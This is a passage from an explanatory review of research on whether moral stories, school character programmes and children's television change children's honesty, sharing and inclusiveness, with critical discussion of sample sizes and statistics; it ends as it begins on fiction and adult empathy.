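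Before any of the tasks, she described a child who had lost a computer game and asked what the child should tell the teacher. Almost all the children said that the child should tell the truth, and only two needed a prompt, but 71 of the 78 then lied to her about the quiz. This may be her most useful result, although it has nothing to do with the type of character.

Other evidence suggests that animal characters can work well. In China, Yao and Enright (2020) read children stories about generosity with animal characters, and the children gave away more stickers than a control group did, whether the story ended well or badly for the main character. Russell and Cain discuss this result as a challenge to the idea that only human characters work. Across the experiments, human characters have at most a small advantage, so parents have little reason to take away an animal story their child loves.

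The Toronto children had no preference between the human and animal books, but the 108 four- and five-year-olds in *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension* preferred animals. They still understood the story better when its characters were human. If children ask for the animal book more often, they will also hear its lesson more often, which a single reading in a laboratory can't measure.

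### Putting the child's name in the book

If similarity to the main character matters most, the ideal character would be the child. Kruse, Faller and Read tested a simple version of this idea with preschool children in California by putting the child's own name into a book about sharing. Other children heard the same book without their name in it, or a book about something else. The researchers measured how many stickers children shared before and after the reading. They also counted how often children referred to themselves while retelling the story, as a sign of whether the children saw themselves in the character.

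Children shared no more stickers after the personalised book than after the ordinary version. More surprisingly, neither version led to detectably more sharing than the unrelated book, even though children had taken in both sharing stories and retold them in more detail than the unrelated one.

Personalised books may still have other benefits. Scientific American describes an experiment in which children learned more new words from them, and talked mostly about their own feelings and experiences as they read. Sharing a name is also a very weak form of similarity. A child called Ella may not think a heroine with her name is much like her if the heroine has a different sort of home and family.

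Having to retell the story may also explain the lack of effect. The Californian and English children both had to do this before they could share again, and the Canadian children apparently did not. Russell and Cain suspect that retelling interrupted the story's effect, because it delayed the sharing by several minutes and made children concentrate on remembering events instead of thinking about what they meant. In their own data, children who mentioned sharing more often while retelling the story were no more generous afterwards. The children in Kara's study, however, had to answer four memory questions after each book, and the human version still did best. Nobody has randomly assigned some children to retell a sharing story and others to go straight to the stickers, which would be an easy way to settle the question.

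### The lesson without the story

None of these experiments shows whether children need a story. An adult could instead tell them directly what is right, which takes less time and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (2020), in *The moral, or the story?*, compared the two approaches in a series of studies with 248 children aged 6 to 8, focusing on fairness rather than generosity. Each child divided eight prizes between two other children, one of whom had done more of a task. Some gave four to each, treating fairness as equality, and others gave more to the child who had done more, treating it as merit. The child dividing the prizes got nothing either way, so selfishness could not affect the result. This makes the task a good test of what children think is fair, but a weaker test of behaviour than a sticker task, because the child gives up nothing by doing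 the right thing.

The researchers tried to change each child's mind by arguing for the kind of fairness the child had not chosen. To measure how often children would switch anyway, they had a separate group of 32 do something unrelated between the two rounds.

In the first study, children heard an illustrated story about beavers dividing wood. The story favoured either equality or merit, but it had no effect. Only about a quarter of the children changed how they divided the prizes. As it became clear that most were not responding, Rottman and colleagues added further measures at the end of the session. In the second study, an adult skipped the story and told children briefly and directly which kind of fairness was better, and this worked very well.

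The story did worse than the direct statement in the first two studies, but format may not be the reason. Only the children who heard about beavers had to work out that a rule for wood also applied to prizes. The third study therefore gave the story and the direct statement the same content, and both described a situation much like the prize task. This time both changed how children divided the prizes, and the change lasted for several weeks.

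The beaver story probably failed because children had to apply its lesson to a very different situation, while the third story probably worked because the situation was similar (near transfer). This is an inference from separate studies, so children were not randomly assigned to one story or the other, and the third study included some older children. Within the third study, children were randomly assigned to hear a story or a statement, and the story had no clear advantage. In the first two studies, it made no difference whether the adult's argument appealed to emotions or to reasons.

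Stories can still help, since Sai and colleagues found that a story about confessing did more for honesty than a plain reassurance. Whether a story is useful may depend on what the child has to lose. A child dividing other people's prizes needs only to know the rule, but one who has just peeked at a toy already knows the rule and needs a reason to follow it.

A story may not have to be about sharing to make children share more. In an experiment by Steinbeis and Over (2017), described by Rottman and colleagues, children aged 6 to 9 gave away more after hearing about a child who showed self-control. Perhaps those children already believed in sharing and the story helped them resist keeping everything. If so, stories about sharing may work only partly by teaching children that sharing is good.

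Well before psychologists began testing picture books, Bryan and Walbek (1970) and Rushton (1975) compared the effects of what an adult preached and what the adult did. Rottman and colleagues cite Bryan and Walbek among experiments in which examples and other social influences changed how children behaved towards others, and Rushton among those in which an adult's words did so. Most moral stories combine words and actions, because a character does something kind and the narrator makes clear that this was good. The sharing-story experiments did not test the two separately. A future experiment could use a book in which the raccoon tells all her friends how important it is to share and then eats the berries herself. If children copy what characters do, as Bandura's theory of imitation predicts, they should keep their stickers after hearing it, at least if nothing bad happens to the raccoon.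 If the story works by reminding them of a rule, they should give some away.

### A few dozen children and one adult

An experiment with 32 children in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if g is at least about 0.7, which is fairly large. With 45 in each group, g must be about 0.6, and with 12 it must be above 1.1. Detecting the difference between the human sharing story and the human busy story in England (g = 0.25) would take about 250 children in each group, far more than any of the sharing-story experiments had. Mixed results are to be expected from groups this small, and the experiments that found an effect probably overestimated it, as with the Washington story.

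The adult's influence is harder to remove. She asks a child to share, reads a book about sharing, and then asks again. Even a four-year-old may realise that she wants the child to give more. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the control children hear a book about seeds or being busy, which doesn't suggest what she wants. Looking away helps a little, and it seems to have convinced some of the English children that they weren't being watched, since 40 per cent of them gave nothing after the story. But the child still knows who asked and who will collect the envelope. When Turkish children explained to the experimenter that they had already shared, they were answering a person who seemed to want something from them. A second adult, with no visible connection to the first, could collect the stickers in another room on another day. If the children who had heard the sharing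 story still gave more, politeness towards the adult who read it would be a much less likely explanation.

Most of the children also had their second chance to share within minutes of the story's end. The exceptions were the Turkish children who had heard the human version, who gave more a week later, and the children in Rottman's third study, who still divided prizes in the new way after several weeks. These results are encouraging, but both groups had already done the same task once since the story. A child who remembers giving four to each last time may do so again to be consistent, even after forgetting the original reason.

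## Whether children understand the moral the author intended

A child can enjoy the story about Mina, remember every detail, and still think the lesson is to take fruit to the park. After following a story, children have to work out its moral before they can act on it. Adults easily overlook this step because the moral seems obvious to them. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* points out that finding a story's theme is harder than remembering each event, because a child has to connect events from different parts of the story.

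Some American advocates of character education have argued that children need to hear moral stories to develop "moral literacy". Narvaez (2002) called this assumption questionable, given what psychologists knew about how people understand texts. If children often miss the moral, this could help explain the mixed results on honesty and sharing.

### Matching the events instead of the message

Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, tested 50 American third graders with an average age of eight and a half, 54 fifth graders who were nearly eleven, and 28 adults from university classes. They wrote four stories. In "Kim", a girl gets too much change at a petrol station and gives it back. In "California", a girl holds a corral gate shut through a stormy night to save her community's cattle. In "Jed", a boy is tempted to neglect his duties at home. In "Malcolm",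 a boy has a friend who is suspected of arson and expects him to lie. The children listened to each story on tape while reading along, so that weak readers could keep up.

The researchers then asked which of four new short stories had the same message. The right answer had different characters and events. The three wrong answers shared the original's actions, characters or setting, but had a different message. For "Kim", the story with the same actions was about someone who pays a restaurant bill and gets change, and the one with the same message was about someone who returns sweets that aren't his (Walker and Lombrozo, 2017, *Explaining the moral of the story*). The table shows the percentage of each group that chose correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

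| Story | Intended lesson | Third graders | Fifth graders | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kim" | Be honest, even with strangers | 14 | 59 | 100 |
| "California" | Persevere to help others | 2 | 35 | 96 |
| "Jed" | Do your duty to others | 18 | 40 | 75 |
| "Malcolm" | Tell the truth, even at great cost | 10 | 48 | 93 |
| All four | | 11 | 45 | 91 |

The third graders understood that they should look for a match, but they consistently preferred the story with the same actions, so they did much worse than they would have by guessing.

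The children did only slightly better when they could choose the moral from a list. For each story, participants picked the two best messages from seven or eight options. The wrong options for "Kim" included "You might get caught if you keep money that isn't yours." Out of eight correct messages across the four stories, third graders found an average of 2.7, fifth graders 4.7 and adults 6.0. Guessing would find about two. Even among the adults, 36 per cent failed to pick both intended messages for "Malcolm", so some of the children's "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings of a story that has more than one point.

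The differences between ages remained large after Narvaez and colleagues controlled for how well each person understood the plot. They could not tell whether the younger children who went wrong had missed the message, forgotten it, been unable to put it into words, or failed to see that it applied to something else.

A child who thinks "Kim" is about money given as change may still hand back extra change at a shop, which is near transfer. She is less likely to realise that the same lesson applies to sweets or a borrowed toy. This may be why the positive stories in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where the children were even younger, needed a request to be like the main character.

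### Be nice to dogs with three legs

Mares and Acosta (2008) found that kindergartners, who are about five, interpreted a moral story very literally. They showed the children a ten-minute episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which Clifford and his friends meet a dog with three legs. The other dogs are afraid of the new dog at first and worry that they might get sick, but he tells them he just wants to be friends, and they all become friends (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *On Kids’ TV, Get With the Program*). The makers wanted to teach children to accept people with disabilities.

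Eighty per cent of the children said the lesson was to be nice to dogs with three legs, according to On Wisconsin's *Tele[re]vision*, an article in the university's alumni magazine. Marie-Louise Mares called this a nice sentiment, but pointed out that children don't meet many three-legged dogs. At most a fifth of the children could have drawn the general lesson about people. Walker and Lombrozo report that the children also did poorly when they could choose the moral from several options or pick another episode with the same lesson, so the difficulty was not only in putting a moral into words, which is hard at five.

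Some children learned a lesson that could do harm. One of the dogs says he is afraid of catching "three-legged dog disease", and a third of the children believed that dogs really could catch it. One child thought the lesson was to be careful "not to get sick, not to get germs". A child who applied that lesson to a disabled classmate would avoid them, which is the opposite of what the programme was meant to teach.

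Mares and Acosta tested whether the scenes of fear were to blame by showing another group an edited version in which the dogs were not afraid of the newcomer. These children still thought the story was about dogs rather than people, though cutting the fear may well prevent a child from worrying about infection.

Such programmes could also mislead children by giving more time to the problem than to the solution. UC Davis notes that in 12 minutes, children often see nine minutes of the problem and three minutes or less of the solution. An adult knows that the ending matters more than what came before it, but a five-year-old may reasonably think that the programme is about whatever takes up most of it.

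Human characters may help children understand a story and apply what it teaches. The preschoolers in *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension* understood a story about people better, at least compared with one whose animals had names such as "fox". *Learning Manners or Misbehavior* (LaMonica, 2023) describes three experiments by Richert and colleagues (2009) in which children heard how a character solved a problem and then were given props to solve a similar one. They used the story's solution more readily when it came from a real person, such as their teacher, than from a fantasy character, such as a talking bug. But two of these experiments had only 34 children each, and human characters had at most a small advantage in the experiments on sharing.

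Animal characters can't be the main obstacle to understanding the moral. All four stories that Narvaez and colleagues wrote had human heroes, and the eight-year-olds still did not understand the intended moral.

### Asking a child why

Walker and Lombrozo tested whether children would find the moral if an adult asked them to explain what happened. In one story, "Tall People", a boy called Jocko visits a town where everyone is taller than he is. The townspeople laugh at him and won't play with him, but then they change their minds and everyone has a wonderful time. The lesson is to be nice to people who are different.

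In the first experiment, 48 children aged 5 and 6 each heard one of four such stories. In the middle and at the end, the experimenter asked half the children to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half only to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). She gave no feedback. The children who explained scored an average of 2.7 out of 4 on finding the lesson, against 1.8 for the others. Both groups remembered the plot equally well, so explaining had not simply made children pay more attention.

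For the hardest question, children chose between two short stories. One had the same lesson as "Tall People" but was about Jenny, who walks on her hands and whom other children at first exclude. The other had Jocko and the tall people in it again, but a different lesson. In the first experiment, explaining made no difference on this question, and both groups did about as well as if they had guessed. When Walker and Lombrozo asked for the most important thing in the story, 50 per cent of the explainers gave the lesson, against 33 per cent of the others. The two researchers report this difference as significant, but with 24 children in each group, chance alone would produce one that large about a quarter of the time.

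The second experiment is more informative. It had 96 children and included a third group who, instead of answering questions, were told the moral: the tall people let Jocko join in because friends don't have to be alike. The experimenter also told every child what a lesson is before testing them. This time the children who explained did best, averaging 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who were told the moral and 2.9 for those who only confirmed events. The advantage of explaining over being told was a g of about 0.6, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1.

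On the hard question, the published statistics imply that 22 of the 32 explainers chose the story with the same lesson, compared with 13 of those who confirmed events and 12 of those who were told the moral. The gaps are large, but these numbers would give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01, not below 0.001 as the paper reports. Hearing the moral helped children to say it afterwards, but not to recognise the same lesson in the story about Jenny. Of the children who were told the moral, 34 per cent gave the lesson in their own words, compared with 41 per cent of the explainers and 13 per cent of those who confirmed events.

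In Rottman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a direct statement was enough, but it was about almost exactly the choice the children then faced. In "Tall People", a child who has heard that it is fine to be friends with different kinds of people must still notice that this applies to a girl who walks on her hands. Telling children the moral may be enough when the next situation is an obvious case of it, and explaining the moral may matter more when it isn't.

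It is unclear why explaining works. Only 9 per cent of the explainers in the second experiment mentioned the lesson in their explanation at the end of the story, so they weren't learning it by saying it aloud. Walker and Lombrozo suggest that looking for a reason pushes children towards broad, simple principles. To explain why Jocko is sad, a child draws on what she already knows about being left out, and his height starts to look like a detail. (Some AI developers have a similar hope when they train models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on examples of it.)

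Parents can easily ask "why?" when they read aloud, but questions don't always help children understand a story's moral. Walker and Lombrozo describe a 14-lesson course by Williams and colleagues in which each lesson covered one story and included a guided discussion of its theme. At the end, the second and third graders who took it still could not apply a theme to real life or identify one that their teachers hadn't covered.

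Asking children questions before the story begins may also help. In Stanford Accelerator for Learning's *Inclusive Inquiry Connections Brief* (2025), teachers describe moving a small-group discussion ahead of a story about kindness, so that children first talked about how they felt and what mattered to them. The teachers thought this prepared children to hear the message. The idea is reasonable to test, but the evidence that it works is very weak because the teachers were judging their own lesson, on their third attempt at teaching it.

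### Better answers or better behaviour?

Walker and Lombrozo came closest to real life with a question about the experimenter's own day. After a story about families who combine their colours to paint a picture, the experimenter said that she and her brother had a dollar each to buy their mother flowers, but a big bunch cost two dollars, and asked what they should do. Across the study's two stories, 84 per cent of the explainers applied the lesson to a question like this, as did 72 per cent of those who were told the moral and 63 per cent of those who confirmed events. Only the difference between the explainers and those who confirmed events was significant, and only just. Many children could probably work out without any story that one dollar and one dollar make two, but every group heard a story, so there was no comparison. The children were also giving advice about somebody else's money.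 Walker and Lombrozo left the effect on moral behaviour to future research.

Television researchers have tried harder to connect children's understanding of a lesson with how they treat others. LaMonica reviewed six studies of programmes with a kind or inclusive message and found that children generally struggled to understand the lesson and behaved no differently afterwards. This is consistent with behaviour depending on understanding, but the programmes may have had no effect for some other reason.

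Separating these possibilities requires improving children's understanding and seeing what else changes. Mares and Acosta (2010) did this by adding short explanations of the lesson to two cartoons about inclusion, which they tested with 128 children aged 4 to 6. Without the explanations, one cartoon had no reliable effect on how inclusive the children were, and the other made them less inclusive than an unrelated cartoon did. Adding the explanations made children more inclusive, and their interpretations of the cartoons statistically accounted for the improvement.

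This is the best evidence that understanding the moral affects more than scores on a comprehension test. But the measures were all based on children's answers, including what they said they would do in situations like those in the cartoon. Children who have the lesson spelled out for them also learn which answers adults want to hear.

Better understanding has improved children's answers, but nobody has yet shown that it improves their behaviour. Most of the children in Kara's study endorsed honesty and then lied to her, which is good reason to doubt that it always would. Asking children to be like a story's hero did increase confessions, but the request put pressure on them as well as making the lesson clearer.

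Understanding may matter most when a child doesn't already know the rule. Most five-year-olds know that they shouldn't lie, so understanding "Pinocchio" better teaches them little. But if a child avoids a classmate in a wheelchair because she thinks she might catch something, a story she understands could correct that factual mistake.

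## School programmes and children's television over weeks or years

Most of the experiments on honesty and sharing gave a child one story on one day. At home and at school, children meet the same lessons repeatedly in books, assemblies and cartoons. There is good reason to expect repetition to have more effect, since a child who misses the point of one story may get it from the next. Weeks of lessons also leave time for practice, which both low-road transfer and Mar and Oatley's account of fiction depend on.

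Repeated exposure to stories is harder to study than a single reading. Researchers have to rely on teachers to deliver the lessons, or on parents to remember what a child watched. They also have to measure conduct in hundreds of children, and the cheapest way to do that is to ask someone how each child behaves.

### Seven programmes in 84 schools

The largest test took place in American primary schools. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports on trials of seven programmes meant to improve children's character and social skills. A different research team tested each programme by randomly assigning schools either to use it for three years or to carry on as usual. The teams assigned whole schools because the programmes were for every pupil in every class.

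The study followed 6,660 pupils in the 84 schools from the start of third grade in autumn 2004, when they were about eight, to the end of fifth grade in spring 2007. Researchers from Mathematica Policy Research used the same measures in every school. They collected information from pupils, caregivers, teachers and principals about the pupils' social and emotional development, behaviour and schoolwork, and about the atmosphere of the school.

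When the researchers pooled the seven programmes and compared the groups year by year, 2 of 60 estimated effects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. When they analysed each programme separately, 16 of 420 effects were significant, where chance would produce 21, and 7 of the 16 were harmful. They also compared how children changed over the whole three years. For individual programmes, 6 of 126 of these effects were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and 4 of the 6 were harmful.

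Ruby and Doolittle found more significant results than expected by chance when they looked at boys and girls separately (8 out of 54) and at children with different levels of risk at the start (41 out of 270). These counts overstate the evidence because outcomes such as aggression and bad behaviour overlap, so a chance difference in one group of children can produce several significant results at once. Ruby and Doolittle concluded that the programmes had not improved outcomes for any particular subgroup.

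Could such a large trial have missed a useful effect? Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so 79 pupils from one school (the average here) provide less information than 79 pupils from 79 schools. The usual correction divides the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* is the share of the variation between pupils that comes from differences between schools. If *ρ* is 0.03, a plausible but assumed figure, the correction is 1 + 78 × 0.03, or 3.34, and the 6,660 pupils are worth about 2,000 independent ones. That would still give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a g of about 0.13, which is much smaller than anything the sticker experiments could detect. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that the programmes had little or no average effect on what the researchers measured. The results for individual programmes are much weaker evidence,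 because each programme had only about a dozen schools, half of them or so in the comparison group. By the same calculation, g would have to be at least 0.33.

The comparison schools also ran activities to develop children's character as part of "standard practice", though fewer than the schools with a programme, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the government research agency that published the results. The trial therefore tested whether adding more of this teaching helps. A school that does none might have more to gain.

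The study also tested whole programmes rather than stories alone. *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education* (Sparks, 2010) lists the seven, of which 4Rs (Reading, Writing, Respect, and Resolution) is the most clearly built around children's books. Others, such as Second Step and PATHS (Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies), mainly teach skills like naming feelings and calming down. Schools did not receive versions with and without stories, so a programme could show no overall effect even if its stories helped or did harm. Researchers who evaluated 4Rs separately reported some benefits after one year and wider ones after two. Those results don't isolate the effect of the stories, because 4Rs also includes discussion, writing and practice at resolving conflicts.

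One supporter of character education told Education Week (2010) that the results gave "a false sense of failure based on limited analysis". Linda McKay, who had advised the Education Department on character education, thought the results supported her view that it works only as "a schoolwide process" involving staff, pupils and parents. This is an odd reading, because all seven programmes were schoolwide and none clearly worked.

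### Lessons built around stories

Programmes that teach mainly through stories test more directly whether stories change behaviour, though their evaluations are smaller. In the Heartwood curriculum, also called An Ethics Curriculum for Children, teachers read aloud stories from many cultures and connect the characters' experiences to pupils' own lives. The curriculum covers seven qualities that its makers regard as universal. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, found one study of Heartwood that met its standards. The study included about 485 pupils in grades 1 to 6.

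In *Tell Me a Story*, Leming (2000) found that the curriculum improved what children knew and understood, but had mixed results for their feelings and behaviour. Results were much better in classrooms where character came up throughout the curriculum. But teachers decided how much to emphasise character, and those who emphasised it most may have been better at teaching it anyway.

The British programme Knightly Virtues retells four classics for children aged 9 to 11: *Gareth and Lynette*, *El Cid*, *Don Quixote* and *The Merchant of Venice*. Each illustrates two or three virtues, such as courage and humility. Pupils read the stories in a personal journal and write about times they have shown the same virtues, or failed to. Arthur, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Knightly Virtues*, evaluated the programme, which their own research centre had developed. Twenty-nine schools started the trial,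 but ten did not finish in time or did not return all the tests, which left 1,089 pupils in 47 classes.

In nearly every school, one year group took the programme and the other had normal lessons. The schools chose which group took it, so some may have picked their keener classes or teachers. All the pupils took a written test before and after, and six practising teachers marked the answers from 0 to 6. The study therefore measured knowledge, or more exactly how well children could write about virtues.

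The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance on three of the four measures, which were understanding virtue words, applying them to modern stories and applying them to historical stories. On the fourth, applying virtues to their own lives, pupils in the programme rose from 1.52 to 2.23, while the others rose from 1.57 to 1.85. The claim that the programme improved this ability by 24 per cent comes from the difference of about 0.4 marks between these gains.

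Pupils had already practised writing about virtues in their own lives in their journals, so doing better at it is near transfer at best. They did not do reliably better at spotting a virtue in a new story. The published margin of error is also too narrow, because the analysis treats pupils in the same class as independent, a problem Arthur and colleagues acknowledge. If a tenth of the variation came from differences between classes of 23, the true margin would be about 1.8 times as wide. The programme's advantage on the final test, 21 per cent with a published interval from 6 to 38, would then no longer be distinguishable from zero. Another reason for caution is that pupils at semi-rural schools gained most, while those at rural schools did worse than their comparison classes, and the researchers did not know why.

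Another of the report's headline claims is that Knightly Virtues closes the gap between religious and other schools. Pupils at religious schools scored 21 per cent higher on applying virtues to their lives before the programme and only 5 per cent higher afterwards. But those figures combine pupils who took the programme with pupils who didn't, so the gap may have narrowed just as much in the second group.

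The evidence about conduct comes from interviews and journals. Children said they had stood up to bullies or become more disciplined about homework. Some parents said they had noticed a difference, while others had seen no change. The researchers interviewed 78 pupils, 10 teachers and 7 parents, but no comparison group, at six schools that already had a relationship with them or had expressed interest in the programme. A nine-year-old who has just spent weeks writing about courage can probably think of a time when he was brave, whether or not he has become braver. Arthur and colleagues acknowledged when they designed the trial that a programme of this size could not accurately measure effects on everyday behaviour, but unfortunately their summary still lists improved behaviour as a finding.

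### Harry Potter and the missing question

A better-known experiment used stories that many children would read for fun. In *The greatest magic of Harry Potter*, Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015) tested whether the novels could make children less prejudiced against immigrants. In the books, some wizards despise those with non-magical parents, and Harry sides with the people they despise.

Thirty-four Italian fifth graders met a researcher once a week for six weeks, in groups of five or six. Half the children heard Harry Potter passages about prejudice. In one, Draco Malfoy insults Hermione because of her parents, and her friends are furious. The researcher then led a discussion about the suffering that prejudice causes. The other half heard and discussed passages on other subjects, such as Harry buying his first wand. A week after the last session, the children rated from 1 to 5 how much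 they would like more pupils from other countries in their school and in their neighbourhood.

The study thus measured a self-reported attitude. The original scale also included a question about conduct ("Do you use words that might hurt immigrants?"), but Vezzali and colleagues dropped it because the scale was more consistent without it.

Average attitudes got slightly worse in both groups, by almost the same amount: from 2.39 to 2.20 among children who heard about prejudice and from 1.94 to 1.76 among the others. The published benefit appears only when the analysis accounts for how much each child wanted to be like Harry. For children well above average on this, the passages about prejudice had a benefit of about one point on the scale. For those well below average, the estimated effect was a harm of about half a point, though chance could explain that.

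A hero plausibly has more influence on children who want to be like him. But the researchers could not randomly assign children to admire Harry, and 34 children are far too few to show reliably that a story affects some children and not others. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the novels from that of the discussions, in which an adult spent six weeks explaining why prejudice is wrong. Children who admired Harry may have paid more attention to the adult.

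In the same paper, Vezzali and colleagues surveyed 117 Italian high-school students about gay people and 71 British undergraduates about refugees. Students who had read more of the books had about the same attitudes, on average, as those who had read fewer (correlations of 0.05 and −0.10). The researchers again found a benefit only when they took into account how students felt about the characters. Since these were surveys, students who already opposed prejudice may have got more out of the novels.

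### Kindness on the screen

Children probably come across many more moral stories on television than in lessons. Researchers call programmes "prosocial" if they show people helping, sharing with or comforting each other. In 2018, Coyne and colleagues pooled 72 studies of prosocial media with 17,134 participants, according to *Early exposure to aggressive and prosocial television content* (Swit, Gath and colleagues, 2026). More exposure was associated with more prosocial behaviour, more concern for others and less aggression.

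Prosocial media was linked more strongly to helping and kind thoughts than to donating or volunteering. This matters for the sticker experiments because giving away stickers is a form of donating. It leaves a child with less, whereas picking up someone's pencils takes only a few seconds. The links were also stronger when the person who needed help was a stranger. The size of the effect depended on study design, participants' age and the kind of media, so a single average for all prosocial media would not mean very much.

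Coyne and colleagues included video games and older audiences as well as children's television, and they combined experiments with studies that only recorded what people chose to watch. In studies without an experiment, kind behaviour may be linked to kind programmes because children who are already kind choose them. In experiments, the measured benefit depends on what the comparison group watches. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (1996), which pooled earlier research on television's positive effects, noted that some experiments compared prosocial content with a control and others compared it with something negative. If children behave better after a cartoon about sharing than after one about fighting, the whole difference may come from the fighting cartoon making behaviour worse.

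The most encouraging evidence on repeated viewing also doesn't show whether children benefited from seeing more kindness or less fighting. Mallawaarachchi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 studies of screen use before the age of six. According to Swit and colleagues, some of these were experiments that replaced violent or unsuitable programmes with educational or prosocial ones, and children's behaviour and social skills improved for a while. A trial in Seattle, which Brenneman (2013) described in *Big Bird Might Help With Early-Childhood Aggression*, also suggested that positive programmes might encourage positive behaviour. These findings are still useful to parents, who can realistically swap one programme for another.

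Swit and colleagues report that nobody had updated the meta-analysis by Coyne and colleagues as of mid-2026. Their own findings are less encouraging than those of the meta-analysis. They used data on 5,338 children in New Zealand whose mothers had named up to three programmes that the child watched most at age two. They then coded about an hour of each of 22 programmes, counting every kind or aggressive act. The programmes averaged 1.37 kind acts and 0.28 aggressive acts a minute. *Fireman Sam* was among the kindest and *SpongeBob SquarePants* among the most aggressive.

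Mothers rated their children's behaviour at ages two, four and a half, and eight. Children who had watched programmes with more kind acts were no kinder at two, and did not become kinder than the others as they grew. One extra kind act per minute, a big difference between programmes, was associated with a score 0.09 points higher on a ten-point scale of prosocial behaviour at age two, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.24. The study had enough children to detect quite a small association.

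This is still limited evidence against prosocial television. Two-year-olds can barely follow a plot, so they may be too young to learn much from one. The researchers counted kind acts, including good manners and praise, but a programme can contain many of these without telling a story with a lesson. They also didn't know how long each child watched each programme, and mothers may not notice small changes in behaviour. But if simply seeing a lot of kindness made children kinder, the researchers should have found at least a small sign of it in six years.

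### Copying the quarrel

Educational programmes might make some behaviour worse. In 2006, Jamie Ostrov and his colleagues first linked educational media to relational aggression, in a study of 78 preschool children. Relational aggression means hurting people through their relationships, for example by spreading gossip or leaving somebody out. Ostrov told Iowa State University (2013) that in preschool it usually consists of threats such as "You can't come to my birthday party".

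Ostrov, Gentile and Mullins (2013) tested the link between educational media and aggression again in *Evaluating the effect of educational media exposure on aggression in early childhood*. They had usable data for 38 children, aged two and a half to nearly five, at four American childcare centres. Parents estimated how many hours a day their child spent on television, films and computer games, and how educational these were. Trained observers watched each child play for 80 minutes in autumn and again in spring, and teachers filled in questionnaires. The observations are a better measure of conduct than any used in the story programmes, because the observers saw children excluding each other instead of hearing about it later.

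Children with more exposure to educational media became more relationally aggressive over about four months, according to observers and teachers. They did not become more physically aggressive. Parents reported a similar increase in relational aggression more than two years later.

Ostrov and colleagues think the cause lies in how these programmes tell stories. Suppose Poppy tells Sam that he can't come to her party unless he gives her his crayon, and he hands it over. They spend most of the episode upset with each other, and in the last two minutes Poppy apologises and they draw a picture together. An adult sees a story about making up, but a four-year-old may have trouble connecting the apology with a threat she saw eight minutes earlier, especially since young children often miss a programme's intended moral. She does remember that the threat got Poppy the crayon. In Bandura's terms, she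 has seen a model rewarded for relational aggression.

This would explain why only relational aggression increased. Ostrov said relational aggression was much more common than hitting in the young children's programmes his team had seen. Most preschoolers also know that they will get into trouble for hitting, and adults are less likely to notice a threat about a party. Mares and Woodard (2005) provide some support. They pooled studies of prosocial television and found worrying results when the positive message came after aggression, although they looked at physical and verbal aggression.

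But Ostrov and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not ask parents at the start of the study which programmes the children were watching, count the quarrels in any programme, or check whether children were copying something they had seen. At the follow-up, parents named favourites that included *Arthur*, *Clifford the Big Red Dog* and *Reading Rainbow*. Parents also decided what counted as educational, and games counted as well as television.

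The statistics are also fragile. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.34 standard deviations more observed aggression, and the published figures imply a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.67. For teachers' ratings, the interval just includes zero. The unadjusted correlation between educational media and teachers' ratings in spring was 0.01, so the result for those ratings depends entirely on controlling for earlier aggression, age, sex and family background in a very small group. The analysis of parents' reports two years later seems to have used only 23 children.

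Even a precisely estimated link would not show that the programmes changed children's behaviour. Ostrov and colleagues point out that children who spend a lot of time with media may get less help from their parents with friendships. Parents might also put on a programme about getting along with others because their child is starting to have trouble with it. The researchers adjusted for earlier aggression, which helps, but this can't remove a difference between families that only starts to affect behaviour during the year.

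The New Zealand study is much larger and gives the theory little support. Swit and colleagues counted relational aggression among the aggressive acts, and many programmes mixed aggression with kindness. They cite an episode of *Bluey* in which a game with toy guns also involves sharing and taking turns. Children who watched more mixed programmes did not have reliably more problems with other children. However, the estimate was imprecise and in the direction of more problems, and mothers did not report relational aggression separately.

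Children who watched more aggressive programmes had slightly more behaviour problems and trouble with other children at age two, but the gap did not widen as they grew up. They also tended to live in poorer areas and have less educated mothers. Swit and colleagues think the children's viewing may have reflected existing differences between them or their families. If so, the same could be true of the families in Ostrov's much smaller study.

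In Mares and Acosta's experiment, one cartoon about inclusion made children's answers less inclusive. This is better evidence that a well-meant story can backfire, because the experiment used random assignment, so differences between families can't explain the result. However, it measured only what the children said.

No experiment has combined the strengths of both studies. Researchers could randomly assign some children to watch ordinary episodes for several weeks and others to watch the same episodes with the quarrel cut to a few seconds. Observers who didn't know which version a child had seen could then count threats and exclusions in the playground. If the theory is right, children who saw the shorter quarrels should make fewer threats.

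Ostrov and colleagues recommend that parents watch with their children and explain how the argument connects to the ending. They warn that a parent who watches in silence may seem to approve of the bad behaviour. A parent could pause when Poppy makes her threat and ask how Sam feels. This takes ten seconds, and the child doesn't have to remember the threat until Poppy apologises.

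## Whether reading fiction makes adults more empathic

Researchers studying adults have mostly tested whether reading fiction makes people more empathic, which is a broader question than whether a story teaches its lesson. If Mar and Oatley are right that fiction gives practice at social life, any good novel should make readers better at understanding other people, whether or not it has a moral.

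The word "empathy" covers both working out what somebody feels and sharing the feeling. A person can be good at the first without doing the second. A con artist, for example, needs to read a victim's feelings but would be hindered by sharing them. The best-known experiments on fiction measured only how well people recognise what others think and feel, so even a clear positive result would not show that readers had become kinder.

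### Chekhov and the potato

In *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (2013), the psychologists Kidd and Castano argued that literary fiction has a special effect because its characters are hard to read, so readers must keep working out what they think and feel. Popular fiction, they said, demands less of this because its characters are more predictable. Since literary quality is hard to measure, they chose works by prize-winning or classic writers.

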